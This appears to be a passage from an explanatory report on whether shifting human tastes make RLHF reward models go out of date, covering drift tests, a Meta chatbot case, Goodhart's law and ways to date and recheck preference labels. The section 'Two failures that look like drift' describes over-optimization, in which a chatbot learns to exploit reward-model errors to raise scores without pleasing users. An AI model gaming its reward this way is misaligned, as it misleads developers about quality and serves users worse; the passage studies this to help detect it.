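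Anyone with dated votes, such as Arena's, could test for drift by training models with several values of γ on the votes up to a given month and comparing how well they predict the next month's votes. If a γ of 1 does best, drift is too small to be worth correcting. A lower value could do best because tastes have changed, or only because recent votes involve prompts and models more like those in the test month, so an analyst would also have to match prompts and models across months.

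Discounting also assumes that people's latest choices are the best guide to what they want. Son and colleagues say they chose to assume this, and note that future users will still get a chatbot fitted to their past preferences. The assumption is doubtful if raters have become tired or careless. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models of some people's choices about who should get a kidney became less accurate over time. Fatigue could explain part of that change, in which case discounting would give the most weight to the worst data.

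### Two failures that look like drift

A reward model can give a chatbot rising scores while people like it no better, even if tastes never change. One cause is over-optimization, in which the chatbot is trained to exploit mistakes that were in the reward model from the start. If the true weight of length had always been 0.10 and the reward model had wrongly learned 0.25, the three extra standard deviations of length would do the same damage as in the example of changing taste.

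On prompts from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day public test, however, the new version hardly changed how regularly people used the chatbot (+0.05%) and reduced how much active users engaged with it by 2.9%. The previous version had raised the same measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

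Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting and now aim for a win rate of about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. Later versions raised engagement again. Gentler training would also reduce the damage from an outdated weight, so the recovery doesn't rule out drift. But Meta released eight versions in about nine months, which left little time for tastes to change between versions. Drift also can't easily explain why the reward model's two evaluations of the same chatbot differed so much.

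The other cause is that the answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. Over-optimization often produces such answers, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains how training moves a chatbot away from the reward model's data. The answers can also change without any training against the reward model, for instance when users bring new topics or a developer uses the model to score another company's chatbot. A reward model that learned the value of extra length from 200-word answers may misjudge 1,000-word answers because the benefit of extra length levels off, even if nobody's taste has changed.

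*CHARM* (2025) shows how such errors could be mistaken for drift. It compared five popular reward models' scores for various chatbots with those chatbots' Arena scores. The two sets of scores mostly rose together, but the reward models overvalued some chatbots, notably ones that developers had trained on preference data. If newer chatbots have more of this training, a reward model will disagree with Arena voters more each year even if the voters' tastes stay the same.

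To find out which failure has occurred, a developer needs to test the reward model on different sets of answers. The table gives the expected results, assuming the raters are comparable at both dates.

| Cause | Old pairs, new verdicts | Chatbot trained against the model | Other new chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of taste | More errors | More errors | More errors |
| Over-optimization | Same as before | More errors | Same as before |
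| Unfamiliar answers | Same as before | More errors if its answers are unfamiliar | More errors |

When people judge old pairs of answers again, only a change of taste should alter their verdicts. Most developers probably don't have these repeat judgments, because they would have to pay people to judge answers that already have labels.

Whether a developer should keep old comparisons depends on whether people's tastes have changed. If tastes are fixed, the old comparisons are still correct, and the developer should keep them and add new ones that cover the chatbot's latest answers. If tastes have changed, the old comparisons pull the model toward choices people would no longer make. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* lists three ways to combine several rounds of data: use only the latest round, keep everything, or draw a sample from each. With ten rounds of equal size, keeping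 everything gives the latest round only a tenth of the weight.

These problems are related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart failure. In regressional failure, choosing whatever scores highest also means choosing lucky errors in the score. In extremal failure, the link between the score and the goal holds in the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. In causal failure, raising the score does nothing for the goal because the two were only correlated. In adversarial failure, someone with different aims games the score. Drift does not seem to be a fifth kind, because Goodhart's law concerns what optimization does to a measure, and a reward model that nobody optimizes against is just out of date. Once training begins, an outdated weight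 does the same harm as a weight that was wrong from the start. The argument for a fifth kind is that the goal stays fixed in the other four, and that an outdated reward model is wrong even if nobody trains a chatbot on it. This argument seems stronger where chatbots themselves change people's tastes, because optimization then moves the goal.

### How developers refresh preference data

Developers have collected new comparisons regularly for years. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it updated its preference models and chatbots about once a week with fresh human feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers rarely put a commercial system through the training process only once, and they keep updating the comparisons, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

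Meta's account is the most detailed recent one. After each release, Nie and colleagues gathered new conversations from users and internal testers. Annotators then ranked answers, either at the end of a saved conversation or while chatting with the character. Meta also rebuilt its rejection-sampling data from the latest conversations for every new version. The stated aim was to keep the data close to what the current chatbot writes, so that the reward model scores fewer answers unlike those it was trained on. This also limits the effect of changing tastes, but only to the extent that new comparisons replace old ones.

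Meta also filtered the pairs by their differences in length and number of emoji, to try to keep its reward model from learning to reward those features for their own sake. This gives some protection against drift too, since a weight the model never learned can't go out of date. But the model may also ignore a real preference for shorter answers.

Nie and colleagues also tested older reward models on later batches of human choices. The models agreed with annotators on roughly 55% to 60% of comparisons from saved conversations and 50% to 55% of those from live chats. Guessing would give 50%, so the old models seem to have been of little use on the new data.

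A change of taste is only one possible reason for the decline in accuracy. The prompts, the chatbots and the questions for annotators had also changed. The answers in each pair may also have become harder to tell apart as the chatbots improved. If the typical difference in score fell from 1 point to 0.4, even a perfect model's accuracy would drop from about 67% to 58%, even if tastes had stayed the same. Asking new annotators to judge some of the earliest pairs again would have shown how much of the decline came from taste.

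Other companies' practice is hard to assess. Lambert describes preference data as the most opaque part of chatbot training, with vendor contracts that often forbid the buyer to publish it. He puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the instructions are still changing. At such prices a developer has good reason to keep using old comparisons, and outsiders cannot check how old they are.

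### Practical checks

The easiest precaution is to date every label. The record should also include the prompt, both answers exactly as the rater saw them, a code for the rater, and the version of the instructions and the voting page. Without these details, a developer who finds that raters' choices have changed can't tell whether their tastes changed or the way the labels were collected did.

With dated labels, a developer can also look for changes in how raters respond to particular features. Meta already compares how often features such as emoji or the phrase "I feel like..." occur in the answers that annotators chose and in those they rejected. It does this to stop training from exaggerating stylistic habits, and it keeps updating its list of features. Repeating the comparison for each batch of labels could give an early sign that raters had come to dislike a phrase, though better chatbots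 or different prompts could produce the same result.

To confirm a change of taste, the developer can have comparable raters judge a fixed sample of saved pairs again, for example once a year. The developer should use the new verdicts to estimate the weights of features, because overall accuracy is too insensitive. In the length example, 2,000 new verdicts would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the weight, after allowing for the other differences between the answers. That is enough to detect a fall from 0.25 to 0.10, which could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy figure based on 50,000 verdicts. Doubling the typical difference in length within a pair gives about the same precision with a quarter of the pairs.

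Thumbs-up votes need their own fixed point of comparison. Chen and colleagues tested a correction on Arena that uses models that never change, and it removed most of the shared drift in "both are bad" votes. A chatbot operator could do something similar by giving a small, randomly chosen share of users an old frozen version. If approval of the frozen version falls from 70% to 64% over a year while approval of the current version stays at 72%, the current version's lead has grown from 2 points to 8, although its own approval rate shows no progress. However, some users would get worse answers. Paying raters to judge saved answers would avoid this, but their standards may not rise at the same pace as the public's.

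Whether to retrain depends on how much a taste has changed and how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those in the old data. The error in the score is the change in the taste's weight multiplied by that distance. If the chatbot's answers are three standard deviations longer than the old ones, a change of 0.15 in the weight of length produces an error of 0.45, or about 10 points of win rate in the earlier example. If they are only half a standard deviation longer, the same change produces an error of less than 0.08, or about 2 points, and the developer could reasonably keep the old model for another year.
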